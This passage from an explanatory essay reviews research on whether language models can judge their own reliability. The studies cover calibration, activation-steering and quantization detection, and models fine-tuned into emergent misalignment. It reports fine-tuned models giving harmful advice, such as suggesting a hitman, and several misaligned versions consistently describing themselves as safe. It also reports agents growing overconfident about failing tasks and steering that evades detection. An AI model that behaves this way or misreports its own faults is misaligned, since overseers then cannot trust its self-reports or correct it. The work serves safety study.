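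A model's choice to answer or delegate can be biased too, just as a driver's answer to "would you drive?" depends partly on how much risk they will accept. OpenAI's models nearly always answered more questions themselves than was best for the team. Some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record. A low rate of delegation could therefore come from overconfidence or from a habit of always trying to answer.

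Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman gave the model a question it had answered earlier, without showing it that answer, and told it that the answer was wrong. To succeed, the model had to work out what it would have said and then give a different answer. Because models change some of their answers when the wording around a question changes, Ackerman added a control in which the model was told that its first answer had been lost in transmission. Some recent models, especially OpenAI's, changed their answers modestly more often when told they were wrong than in the control.

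### Predicting success on coding tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would solve each of 1,140 short programming problems. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most did somewhat better than chance at predicting which problems they would solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models showed no such trend.

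Barkan and colleagues then offered each model a series of nine jobs, chosen so that it could do about half of them. The model earned $1 if it accepted a job and succeeded, and lost $1 if it accepted and failed. A model that accepted every job would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the jobs it could do would average 50 cents per job offered. After each job it accepted, the model learned whether it had succeeded.

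Claude Sonnet 3.5 at first accepted far too many jobs, but by the fifth job it accepted about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed and continued to earn about nothing. Sonnet had some ability from the start to tell which jobs it could do, and that ability didn't improve, but it couldn't profit from it while it accepted nearly everything. This is hopeful because it suggests that a stricter threshold can make a poorly calibrated self-assessment useful. All the models made roughly sensible decisions given their stated chances of success, so those statements seem related to how they acted.

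In the last experiment, ten models tried to fix real software bugs, using up to 70 tool calls per task. After each call, they estimated their chance of eventually succeeding. Most models' estimates didn't improve as they learned more about the task, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they would complete, which at first made their estimates more informative. Then their confidence also slowly rose on tasks they would fail, and their estimates became less informative than at the start.

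An agent may therefore deserve less trust when it says it is on course late in a long task than when it says so near the beginning. Asking again after it has submitted its work may help, because several Sonnet models became better at telling successes from failures when reviewing their answers. Models with reasoning switched on did no better than the others, unlike on the life expectancy questions. The newest models in this experiment were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so we don't know whether newer agents have the same problem.

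### Learning from feedback

A model that can't judge itself directly might still learn from its record, as Carmen could by remembering how often she got puzzles wrong on the drug. Yin and colleagues tested this by giving a model exam questions and having a second model, playing a user, respond to each answer. Each simulated user was an expert in three subjects, and was supposed to confirm right answers and correct wrong ones in those subjects. In other subjects, the user accepted right answers and either accepted wrong ones too or sounded unsure about them. After 50 questions, the first model read the history and estimated its accuracy in each subject.

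Reading the history made the estimates worse for 15 of the 18 models. GLM-5, for example, was off by about 10 points on average before it saw any feedback and by 43 points afterwards. When they got a correct verdict on every answer, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were off by about 1 point or less, so reading a history isn't the main difficulty. Qwen2.5-7B was still off by 16 points, so smaller models may also have trouble adding up the verdicts.

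When Yin and colleagues reversed 30% of the verdicts at random, GPT-5.5 was off by 28 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 24. They would be off by roughly that much if they accepted every verdict as correct, because the reversals would make a model that gets nearly everything right appear to be right about 70% of the time.

Real users may be even less reliable than the simulated ones, because people often ask about things they can't check and so have no reason to object to a wrong answer. A model that relied on their reactions would learn little about its confident errors. Even accurate records may not help much with new questions. In a test with tool-using models, Yin and colleagues used each model's results on four questions in a subject to predict its results on the next four. These predictions were better than the model's overall average for only two of the six models and set-ups they tried,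 and the models' own estimates were better for only one.

### Whether a model's self-description is about itself

Models can also describe how they tend to behave, for instance whether they would abandon a correct answer because the user disagrees. This is a form of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how often models did this in different subjects, along with other behaviour such as lying under pressure and misusing tools, then asked each model to predict its own rates. Across nine sets of tests, the predictions had a correlation of only 0.04 with what the models did.

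When Blandfort and Pawar showed the models the exact test questions, the correlation between the models' predictions about themselves and their behaviour rose to 0.24. Given the same questions, the models' predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched each model's behaviour about equally well, at 0.28. The average of other models' predictions about themselves did slightly better, at 0.35. So when models describe themselves, they seem to be mostly describing AI assistants in general.

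Asking about "you" made the answers more flattering. The models predicted rates of harmful behaviour that were 15 points lower for themselves than for a typical AI agent, and their predictions for themselves were often exactly zero. One likely reason is that a model treats "would you?" as a question about its principles and answers "I would not", while it answers a question about typical agents by estimating how often the behaviour happens. Similarly, a driver who says "I'd never drive drunk" may be stating a principle rather than describing what he has done.

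On sycophancy, some models rated themselves strong in exactly the subjects where they gave in most. Such self-reports can still be useful if we know to reverse them, like the first impressions of Schoenfield's weather-watcher. When Blandfort and Pawar used other data to work out which models' self-reports to reverse, the correlation for one type of question rose from 0.23 to 0.35. But self-reports were backwards mainly for sycophancy, and only in some models, so reversing them in general would usually make them worse.

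More capable models did not clearly describe themselves more accurately. On four of the tests, the self-reports of the frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) correlated with their behaviour only 0.02 more strongly than those of smaller models. The margin of error on that difference runs from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is quite possible. *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (Prato, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found stronger evidence that scale helps. It asked models to list everything they knew about particular topics, and sufficiently large ones showed an understanding of how much they knew.

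These results may differ because the models were asked about different things. While a model is answering a question, its internal signals can carry information about how uncertain the answer is, and the newer models Ackerman tested made some use of that information. How often a model gives in to users is a pattern across many conversations, and a single conversation may not show it. Blandfort and Pawar suggest a similar explanation. They also trained four models on records of each model's own behaviour. The training improved predictions of that behaviour but also changed the behaviour itself, and the improvement didn't extend to other kinds of behaviour.

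### Errors that models share

Confident failures are spread unevenly across subjects. In the figures from Yin and colleagues, models scored below 50% on seven of the 80 combinations of model and puzzle type, and all seven involved two of the ten types. Four were in sorting words, by models from three companies. The other three were in working out dates, where all three OpenAI models scored below 50% and every other model scored at least 80%. Errors in the automatic scoring could explain some of these clusters. Even so, someone who found a model's self-assessments reasonable on most kinds of puzzle could easily miss the kind where it fails.

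Different models also tend to find the same subjects hard, so other models' scores are a much better guide to a model's weak subjects than its own predictions. On exam questions, Blandfort and Pawar found that other models' average scores in each subject had a correlation of 0.83 with the model's own scores. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.06, or 0.43 when it was given the exact questions.

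It also means that a second model is least likely to be a good check in the subjects where people most need one. The strength of the two models' agreement as evidence in those subjects depends on whether they choose the same wrong answers. Doing badly in the same subject doesn't prove that they choose the same ones, because two models could both get half of the physics questions wrong and rarely make the same mistake.

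Copies of one model sometimes answer the same question differently. When Ackerman's models chose to answer a question themselves, their answer differed from their earlier one nearly 30% of the time. Asking several copies can therefore reveal some of the answers that a model is unsure of. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) uses this idea with older models such as GPT-4o. It splits a response into claims and bases the confidence in each partly on whether repeated responses agree. This worked fairly well on factual questions but failed in some cases on questions with a false premise. Such a question could well mislead every copy in the same way, and their agreement would then make the error look more reliable.

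## Whether language models notice when their weights, activations or outputs are altered

Researchers can alter a language model much more precisely than they can intoxicate a volunteer. They can round off its weights or shift its activations in a chosen direction, ask the altered and unaltered versions the same question, and count how many altered versions answer that nothing is wrong. These experiments are the closest equivalent to giving people alcohol and asking how they feel, but most of them ask the model what somebody has done to it rather than whether it is performing worse than usual.

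### Quantized models

Izawa and colleagues questioned four open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion weights (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B) at 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight. They asked each version whether anyone had modified it, whether it was quantized, and whether its weights had 16, 8 or 4 bits. They asked each question in 240 ways and shuffled the options so that a model couldn't appear to detect changes just by habitually picking the first option.

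The 8-bit models answered much as the 16-bit ones did, so their answers gave almost no evidence of which version was running. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B reported being quantized more often, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B hardly changed their answers. The results also differed so much between quantization methods that the margins of error approached 20 percentage points. Izawa and colleagues suspect that some methods damaged the models badly enough to make their answers erratic, which wouldn't show that the models noticed the damage.

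Showing the models their own work didn't consistently improve their reports either. The researchers showed each model one of its answers to an ordinary question and then asked about its condition again, much as doctors have shown patients with anosognosia videos of themselves.

Yet the models' internal signals contained plenty of information about their precision. Izawa and colleagues gave all three versions of a model the same questions and trained a simple classifier, which only computes weighted sums of the signals, to tell the versions apart. Before the first quantized layer, the classifier was right a third of the time, no better than chance. Immediately after that layer it was right nearly every time, and its accuracy stayed above 80% through the last layer.

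### Not knowing your bit-width

A model that is wrong about its bit-width can still be right about how well it performs, just as a drinker who can't guess his blood alcohol level may still know that he is unfit to drive. Izawa and colleagues also measured how far each quantized version's score had dropped on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions. They used up to five quantization methods per model, including plain rounding to the nearest value and AWQ, which adjusts the rounding to limit the damage.

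| Model | Score at 16 bits | Change at 8 bits | Change at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.6 | +0.1 to +0.4 | −0.3 to −2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.0 | −0.4 to +0.1 | −3.2 to −6.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.2 | −0.2, but −18.8 with AWQ | −2.8 to −4.9, but −25.5 with AWQ |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.1 | −0.1 | −1.3 to −2.5, but −43.3 with plain rounding |

Of the 16 versions at 8 bits, 15 scored within half a point of the original. If one of them answers that it hasn't been modified, the answer is false, but the model isn't impaired in any way that matters to a user. The answer therefore shouldn't count as a failure to notice impairment.

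Only three of the 32 quantized versions lost more than 7 points, and those are the ones that matter to the argument for believing the drinker. The averages are not much use for studying them. Qwen3-32B's 4-bit average, for example, combines a version that lost 43 points with two that lost less than 3. Even the worst version was impaired only at some things, since it lost just 4 points on a second set of reasoning problems. A fairer question would have been "Are you making more mistakes than usual?", although a model with no memory of its normal performance might not be able to answer that either.

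### Teaching a model to report its precision

Izawa and colleagues trained models to report their bit-width, but this worked only for the kind of quantization used in training. They attached the same small set of extra weights to the 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions of a model and trained it to give the right answer in each. All three versions read identical text, so the right answer could only come from their internal signals. Accuracy passed 90% within about 600 training steps and eventually reached 100%, even for questions worded in new ways. When the researchers repeated the training with three identical 16-bit copies labelled as different versions, accuracy stayed at chance.

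The training had used a quantization method called GPTQ. When the researchers tried the extra weights on models quantized with AWQ or plain rounding, every 8-bit model reported having 16 bits. Accuracy also collapsed when they kept GPTQ and only changed how many weights shared a rounding scale. Training on GPTQ and AWQ together didn't solve the problem. The models seem to have learned to recognise the effects of particular kinds of quantization rather than quantization in general.

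The trained models also became more likely to call themselves abnormal or quantized at every precision, including 16 bits. This lowers the miss rate by raising the false alarm rate. Izawa and colleagues suggest training a model to remember what its unquantized signals look like and to report any departure from them. This would give the model a baseline, something like a drinker's memory of being sober, but they haven't tried it yet.

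### Inserted thoughts and the habit of saying yes

Activation steering allows a different kind of test. To find the direction for a concept such as dust, researchers take a model's internal signals when it reads about dust and subtract its average signals for other words. They then add this direction, v, to the signals h at some layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here α is the strength of the injection. The injection doesn't change the text the model reads, so the model can't detect it from the text.

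In 2025, Lindsey told Anthropic's Claude models that he could inject "thoughts" into their minds, and that he would do so in some trials but not others (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, *Can LLMs Introspect?*, 2026). The models reported some of the injections and very rarely reported one that hadn't happened, but they missed many. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) describes their detection as unreliable.

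An injection can also make a model say "yes" even if the model has detected nothing. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Llama-3.1-8B as it read a sentence, then asked whether it had detected an injected thought. Models score each possible next word, and each extra point makes a word about 2.7 times as likely. Without an injection, "NO" scored 3.96 points higher than "YES", making "NO" about 52 times as likely. The strongest injection into the first layer cut that lead by 3.19 points. If we count any shift towards "YES" as a detection, the model was right 97.3% of the time.

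Then the researchers made the same injections and asked questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" The lead of "NO" over "YES" shrank by 3.22 points. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts for the two kinds of question were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999. The injection had made the model more likely to say yes to any question. Even with the injection, "NO" was still 0.77 points ahead on average, about twice as likely as "YES", so the model would usually have denied noticing anything in an ordinary conversation.

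A "yes" caused by this bias can still be evidence that somebody has altered the model, because the unaltered model says yes less often. Similarly, if a man agrees with everything after six drinks but not before, his agreeing that he is drunk is evidence that he is, but he would also agree that he is fit to drive. A general bias towards yes would lower the miss rate for "Is anything wrong?" and raise it for "Are you working normally?", so experimenters should ask both. The bias can also go the other way, as when Hahami and colleagues injected concepts at layer 8 or later and the model became slightly more inclined to say no.

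### Finding the disturbed sentence

To get around the model's general tendency to say yes, Hahami and colleagues showed it ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and asked which it was. The model picked the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In another test, they injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths, and the model picked the one with the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

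These are the best results from many settings, and they depend on injecting the concept in the first few layers. Hahami and colleagues found that the parts of the model that carry information between words picked up the disturbance almost at once, but the model needed many more layers to turn this into an answer. The disturbance also faded as it passed through the layers. When the concept was injected in a late layer, too few layers remained for this, and accuracy fell to chance.

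The location test can't show how often the model misses an injection, because the model had no chance to deny one. The researchers wrote the start of its reply ("Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE") and looked at which number it would add. A model that picks the right sentence might still have denied the injection if given the choice. Writing part of a model's reply for it, known as prefilling, also alters its output. Fonseca Rivera and Africa treat noticing prefilling and noticing steering as separate abilities, so a model might have one without the other.

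Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or nowhere, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". A model that answered "none" after an injection had missed it. Some wrong answers named the wrong position instead, so the miss rate can't be higher than the total share of wrong answers.

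| Model | Named the right position | Correctly answered "none" | Highest possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% | 56% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% | 34% |

By these figures, an undisturbed Gemma was at least 2.6 times as likely to answer "none" as a disturbed one. The minimum is 2.0 for Qwen and only 1.1 for Llama. These likelihood ratios are modest, even though Zou and colleagues had chosen the layer, the strength and the 300 concepts for which the models did best.

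The results also depended on details unrelated to the disturbance, which makes Llama's reports less trustworthy. In undisturbed trials, Llama falsely reported an injection about 3% of the time when the ten positions were labelled with letters in alphabetical order, and 87% of the time when they were labelled with digits in a random order.

Random disturbances may be a better model of damage than injected concepts, because alcohol impairs people without making them think about a particular concept. When Zou and colleagues injected random directions of the same size, the models located them less often than chance. But *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues in which models learned during their ordinary training to locate random noise, and also places where the experimenters had switched off some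 of the models' signals.

### Odd instructions and inner disturbances

Singh and colleagues asked whether models that report an injected thought are detecting the injection or just noticing that something is unusual. In Lindsey's design, the only unusual trials were the ones with an injection. Singh's team therefore added trials that left the model's internal signals alone but opened the prompt with a strange passage telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept and had to mention it in every reply.

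Lindsey's result replicated in Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which detected a fair number of injected thoughts and raised few false alarms in ordinary trials. But they also reported injected thoughts after reading the strange passage. Three other models did worse. The table gives the share of trials in which each model reported an injected thought when the only other option was to report that nothing had happened.

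| Model | Nothing done | Concept injected | Strange passage in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 11% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 36% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Gemma reported an injected thought over four times as often after reading the strange passage as after a real injection. The mistake is understandable, because the passage does introduce a thought in a loose sense, and none of the other answer options fit better.

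When Singh and colleagues added the option that someone had manipulated the prompt, the models still couldn't reliably tell injected thoughts from manipulated prompts. In one version of the test, Llama-3.1-70B reported an injected thought after 40% of real injections, a manipulated prompt after 38% and nothing unusual after 22%. It reported an injected thought only 17% of the time after the strange passage, so it could partly tell the two apart. But it seems to have mostly detected that something was unusual, without identifying what.

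Singh and colleagues conclude that results like Lindsey's don't show that models monitor their own internal states. They want evidence that a model represents its own signals as such, because a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a signal got too large, and would often be right without any introspection. Zou and colleagues require less. They count detecting an internal change as introspective access if the report depends on the change, comes from inside the model, and isn't just the result of the change making a particular word more likely.

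A model that reports a fault whenever something seems strange might be good enough for deciding whether to trust it. Similarly, a friend deciding whether to let someone drive needs him to report feeling strange when he is drunk and not when he is sober, but doesn't need him to know that alcohol is the cause. Llama-3.1-70B was about three times as likely to report that nothing unusual had happened in ordinary trials (66%) as after an injection (22%), so that report is weak but useful evidence that the model is unaltered. The more practical problem is that strange prompts are common, and if a model reports a fault whenever it gets one, users will soon ignore its reports.

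A model can also notice that something is wrong without knowing what it is. According to Singh and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald found that models that detect an injected concept often can't name it and guess common concepts instead. Even a correct name is weak evidence that the model noticed the injection, because injecting "dust" makes the model more likely to write "dust" either way.

### Information that doesn't reach the answer

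Researchers can often detect an alteration from a model's internal signals when the model doesn't report it. This doesn't show that the model knows about the alteration and can't say so. Similarly, a blood test can measure alcohol whether or not the person feels its effects, so the result doesn't show that they know how drunk they are.

Rubin and colleagues compared the two kinds of detection at different stages of training in OLMo 3 32B, whose developers have published copies saved at many points along the way. Each copy read nine sentences, one of which had an injection four times as large as the model's typical signals. A simple classifier then tried to identify which sentence had the injection from the model's signals just before the model answered. The table below gives the share of correct answers.

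| Stage of training | Classifier | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The classifier performed almost as well early in training as at the end, while the model had to learn to answer. The classifier even got 37.2% right on an untrained copy of the model with random weights, which could not have had any self-knowledge. An injection leaves a trace that spreads to later words, and a classifier trained on a few hundred labelled examples can find it.

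The near-perfect accuracy of Izawa and colleagues' classifier calls for the same caution. Each quantized version has its own fixed rounding errors, which leave a consistent mark on its signals that the classifier learned to recognise. The result shows that information about precision exists in those signals, so training could in principle connect it to the model's answers, but it doesn't show that the model has any sense of its precision that it fails to express.

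The gap can also depend heavily on where the model is altered. When Rubin and colleagues moved the injection from layer 0 of the released model to layer 6, its own answers fell from 89.6% correct to 37.7%, so testing only layer 6 would have made the model look much less capable.

Models sometimes seem to carry information partway to an answer and then suppress it. Zou and colleagues found one or two components in each model that help select which position it reports, and a separate group of 32, about 3% or 4% of the components of that type, that affect whether it reports any position. When they reset this second group to its undisturbed state, the models tended to answer "none" even though the information about the position was still available. This is better evidence than a classifier's success because the researchers changed the models' reports by changing the components. Fonseca Rivera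 and Africa describe similar work by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who found signs of detection inside open-weight models and found that the final layers suppressed those signs.

If that is right, some models may miss alterations partly because their threshold for reporting a problem is high. A model that has learned in training that "nothing is wrong with me" is nearly always the right answer could need a lot of evidence before it gives any other answer. Its developers might then reduce misses by lowering that threshold, but false alarms would increase.

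Some apparent self-knowledge requires no access to a model's internal states. Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal signals, and found that the model could learn from examples which group a new sentence belonged to. Singh and colleagues showed that a simple classifier did just as well using only the words. When they defined the groups in a way unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always picking the larger group. Similarly, a man can correctly report that he is drunk by counting his empty glasses. His report can be useful, but this method will fail if someone has spiked his drink.

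### Training models to notice steering

Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven models to report injected concepts, and the trained models did much better than the untrained versions. They used 500 concepts for training and tested the models on 121 others. Training raised Qwen2.5-32B's detection rate from 7.9% to 95.5%, and the trained model also named the concept in 71.2% of cases. Four other models detected over 85% of injections, while DeepSeek 7B and Llama 3 8B detected 50% and 43%. None of the seven reported an injection in its 125 undisturbed trials, though with that number of trials, a model's true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.4%.

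These figures are excellent compared with how well drinkers judge their own impairment. Qwen2.5-32B reported no injection at least 97.6% of the time when there had been none, and 4.5% of the time when there had been one. That report was therefore about 20 times as likely when there had been no injection, which is close to the likelihood ratio in the party example.

But the training worked only for injections that resembled those used in training. On Gemma 2 9B, the researchers tried ten other ways to calculate the direction that represents a concept, with all the directions scaled to the same size. The trained model detected around 90% or more of the injections whose directions were closest to those in its training, at most 9% of those with quite different directions, and none of the random ones. This was partly deliberate, since the training had included random noise as something to ignore.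 Like the models that had learned to recognise one kind of quantization, this model had learned to recognise a particular kind of disturbance, so someone could steer it unnoticed by choosing another method.

Being able to detect the steering didn't help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa asked five models factual questions while steering them towards wrong answers. Every trained model gave the intended wrong answer more often than its untrained version, and for Gemma 2 9B the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. The models had to answer every question, so they couldn't abstain the way a person who knows he is drunk can decide not to drive.

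### Whether stronger alterations are noticed more often

The argument for believing the drinker depends on the miss rate falling as impairment gets worse, and trained models show the equivalent pattern for steering. After its training, Gemma 2 9B missed all of the injections at a strength of 0.5, 44% at a strength of 1 and 6% at a strength of 2.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa had predicted a sharp rise like this. If a model's signals vary from prompt to prompt in a roughly normal way, the best possible detector can separate disturbed from undisturbed signals by:

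d′ = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

This is the same d′ that measures how well a person does a task. Σ describes how the signals normally vary, and the square root measures how much the injected direction stands out from that variation. Doubling the strength α doubles d′. A detector that tolerates 5% false alarms would catch 26% of injections at a d′ of 1, 64% at 2 and 99% at 4. The formula also implies that a large push is hard to notice in a direction where the signals already vary a lot.

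Like the simple model of the party, the formula assumes that however strong the disturbance is, the noise stays the same and the detector keeps working. These assumptions may not be true of an impaired model.

Results from untrained models are less reassuring. In Hahami and colleagues' yes-or-no test, detection seemed to improve with strength, rising from 59.5% to 97.3% for injections into the first layer, but the model's bias towards answering yes explains all of that improvement. Their comparison test is better evidence of some sensitivity to strength, since the model was better at telling a strength of 7 from 3 than 5 from 3. In the location test, though, the model did best at moderate strengths, and the researchers suggest that stronger injections disrupt the processing it needs to answer. When Singh and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-70B at strengths from 1 to 8, it detected injections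 most accurately at 2. So in untrained models, detection may improve with strength up to a point and then get worse. The same pattern is a concern in severely impaired people.

A model may not need to detect a very strong injection itself, because anyone reading its output can see the effect. At the highest strength in the factual test, 55% of the untrained Qwen2.5-32B's answers were incoherent. The dangerous range of strengths is where a model still writes fluently but is often wrong. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's training seems to have widened that range. The trained models stayed fluent under strong steering, and a disproportionate number of their fluent answers were the wrong answers the researchers were steering them towards.

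Like the number of bits, the strength of an injection measures how much a model has been altered, not how badly it is impaired. A model may clearly detect an injected thought of London while its arithmetic barely changes. A model can also be severely impaired with no injection to detect. Training Gemma 2 9B to report injections cut its score on school maths problems from 82.8% to 13.0%. In trials without an injection, it correctly reported that there was none, but the researchers didn't ask it whether its maths had got worse.

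## What language models trained into harmful behaviour say about themselves

Fine-tuning can make a model behave badly without making it much less skilled. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with code containing security flaws. The answers were only code and didn't mention the flaws. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Models with this problem have suggested that a bored user try expired medicines, and that a user fed up with their husband consider hiring a hitman. On a selected set of questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were harmful, compared with none of the original's.

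A model is **misaligned** if it acts against the intentions of its developers or the interests of its users. Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that they became misaligned in general, which they call **emergent misalignment**. This spread from one narrow task to general behaviour seems to depend on what the training examples imply about the assistant's motives. When the user in the examples asked for the same insecure code, for example for educational purposes, the model didn't become harmful in the same way.

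Emergent misalignment affects how models behave more than it affects their skills. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 sets of examples known to cause it, and tested their science knowledge, school maths and ability to follow instructions before and after. Six models' scores changed by less than 2 points on average, and the other two models lost about 6 and 7 points. But the models also gave fewer coherent answers after fine-tuning, with a drop of 26 percentage points in one case, so their skills weren't entirely unaffected.

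A model trained into harmful behaviour may still be able to give good advice, so its impairment differs somewhat from a drunk driver's. It is still a good test of self-reports, because its behaviour has moved far from normal, anyone who reads its answers can see the difference, and it can probably still recognise a harmful answer. If models miss only subtle faults, such as the slight losses that quantization usually causes, they should be able to report their own harmful behaviour.

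### Self-ratings that follow the harm

The first results were encouraging. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned each of three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (full, mini and nano) on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure code. They then tried to realign each model by fine-tuning it again on the same kind of questions or tasks, this time with correct answers or secure code.

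To measure harm, the researchers asked every version 320 provocative questions ten times each, had GPT-4.1 score the answers, and kept only the most harmful answer to each question. They also asked each version to describe itself on six pairs of traits, such as good or evil and harmless or harmful. The models answered by choosing a word, giving a number, rating a statement about themselves, or choosing which language to reply in. In the language version, the instructions might say that harmless agents always answer in French and harmful ones in German. The table shows the results on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), averaged over the three sizes.

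| Version | Harmfulness of answers | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Trained on wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Trained on insecure code | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Wrong trivia answers, then correct ones | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.22 |

On average, the harmful versions rated themselves 0.53 and the realigned ones 0.19. The conversations contained no examples of the models' bad behaviour, so the models couldn't have based their ratings on reading their own output. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that such self-ratings could help developers monitor models, but warn against relying on them alone because a deceptive model might misreport itself.

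The self-ratings are less impressive for individual models. After realignment on trivia, GPT-4.1 nano still had a quite harmful score of 0.60 but rated itself only 0.14. GPT-4.1 mini had the same score before its realignment and rated itself 0.67. The full GPT-4.1 also rated itself 0.14 after its training on secure code, but it was fairly harmless, with a score of 0.17. A self-rating of 0.14 could therefore come from a model that had mostly recovered or from one that hadn't. The second round of training seems to have changed nano's description of itself much more than its behaviour.

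Across all 15 versions, the models' self-ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the harmfulness of their answers. This falls to roughly 0.7 without the three original models, which were near zero on both measures. Vaugrante and colleagues also described situations, such as one in which telling the truth conflicted with the model's objectives, and asked which of two courses of action the model would take. These choices correlated more closely with harmfulness, at 0.90, but the realigned nano model nearly always chose the good option there too.

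### Harmful models that describe themselves as safe

Two months later, *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) reported a much less reassuring result from an experiment with more kinds of training data. The researchers fine-tuned six copies of Qwen 2.5 32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, each on a different set of harmful examples: risky financial advice, dangerous advice on extreme sports, bad medical advice, insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice.

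The researchers then showed each version descriptions of two AI systems and asked which it resembled more. For example, one system might be cautious and challenge stereotypes, while the other dismissed gender equality as unnecessary. They ran 150 trials, asking ten times in each and taking the majority answer. The versions trained on financial, sports and medical advice picked the misaligned system in 96% to 100% of trials. This was accurate, since they gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts to 87% to 93% of 350 test questions.

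The other three versions picked the aligned system every time. Yet the insecure-code version gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts to 65% of the questions, the security version to 97% and the legal version to 92%. Counting the worst of ten answers makes any model look worse than a single conversation would, but that can't explain figures this high, because the original GPT-4.1 models averaged only 0.07 when Vaugrante and colleagues counted their worst answers to similar questions.

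A model can therefore have a severe fault and consistently deny it. If picking the aligned description counts as reporting no impairment, three of the six versions missed their fault, including the most harmful one. The argument for believing the drinker needs severe faults to be missed less often, and this result points the other way. But six versions are far too few to show how the miss rate changes with severity, and running more trials on each would not fix that. If the original Qwen also always picks the aligned description, that choice is only twice as likely from the original as from one of the six harmful versions chosen at random.

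The three versions that denied their fault did give some sign of it on other questions. Using the same four ways of answering as in the GPT-4.1 experiment, they rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41 on the scale from aligned to misaligned, while the original rated itself 0.04. Their ratings alone would suggest that all three were more aligned than not, but comparing them with the original's shows that something had changed. However, fine-tuning on good advice might also raise a model's rating. Weckauff and colleagues compared these versions only with the untouched original, so we don't know how many false alarms this comparison would produce.

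### Which answer would you give?

Weckauff and colleagues also showed each version one of its own answers beside an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to write. The original Qwen had written each alternative as the opposite of the real answer, so every pair contained one harmful and one harmless answer. The researchers repeated both this test and the choice between two descriptions with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

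| Training data | Qwen: picked the misaligned description | Llama: picked the misaligned description | Qwen: recognised its harmful answers | Llama: recognised its harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 96% to 100% | 95% | 99% | 90% |
| Extreme sports advice | 96% to 100% | 81% | 93% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 96% to 100% | 76% | 88% | 67% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 1% | 14% | 25% |
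| Bad security advice | 0% | 10% | Mostly rejected them | 30% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 14% | Mostly rejected them | 41% |

The insecure-code version of Qwen recognised 97% of its harmless answers as its own, but only 14% of its harmful ones. The three versions that said they were misaligned recognised nearly all their harmful answers, but performed at or below chance on their harmless ones.

None of these versions seems to have recognised its own writing. A model could produce these results by always picking the harmful answer or always picking the harmless one, depending on how it describes itself. The test is therefore close to repeating the first question with examples, and it adds less evidence than an independent test would. Still, the test makes it less likely that the models were just reacting to the wording of the two descriptions.

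Admitting to being misaligned also didn't help a model predict its own behaviour. Weckauff and colleagues asked each version to predict, before answering a question, how harmful a judge would rate its answer on a scale from 1 to 5. All six versions overestimated the harm of their harmless answers and underestimated the harm of their harmful ones. Seeing the actual answer first helped only a little. Regression to the mean could explain this pattern, but the versions that admitted their fault predicted about as well as those that denied it.

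### Admitting a fault in character

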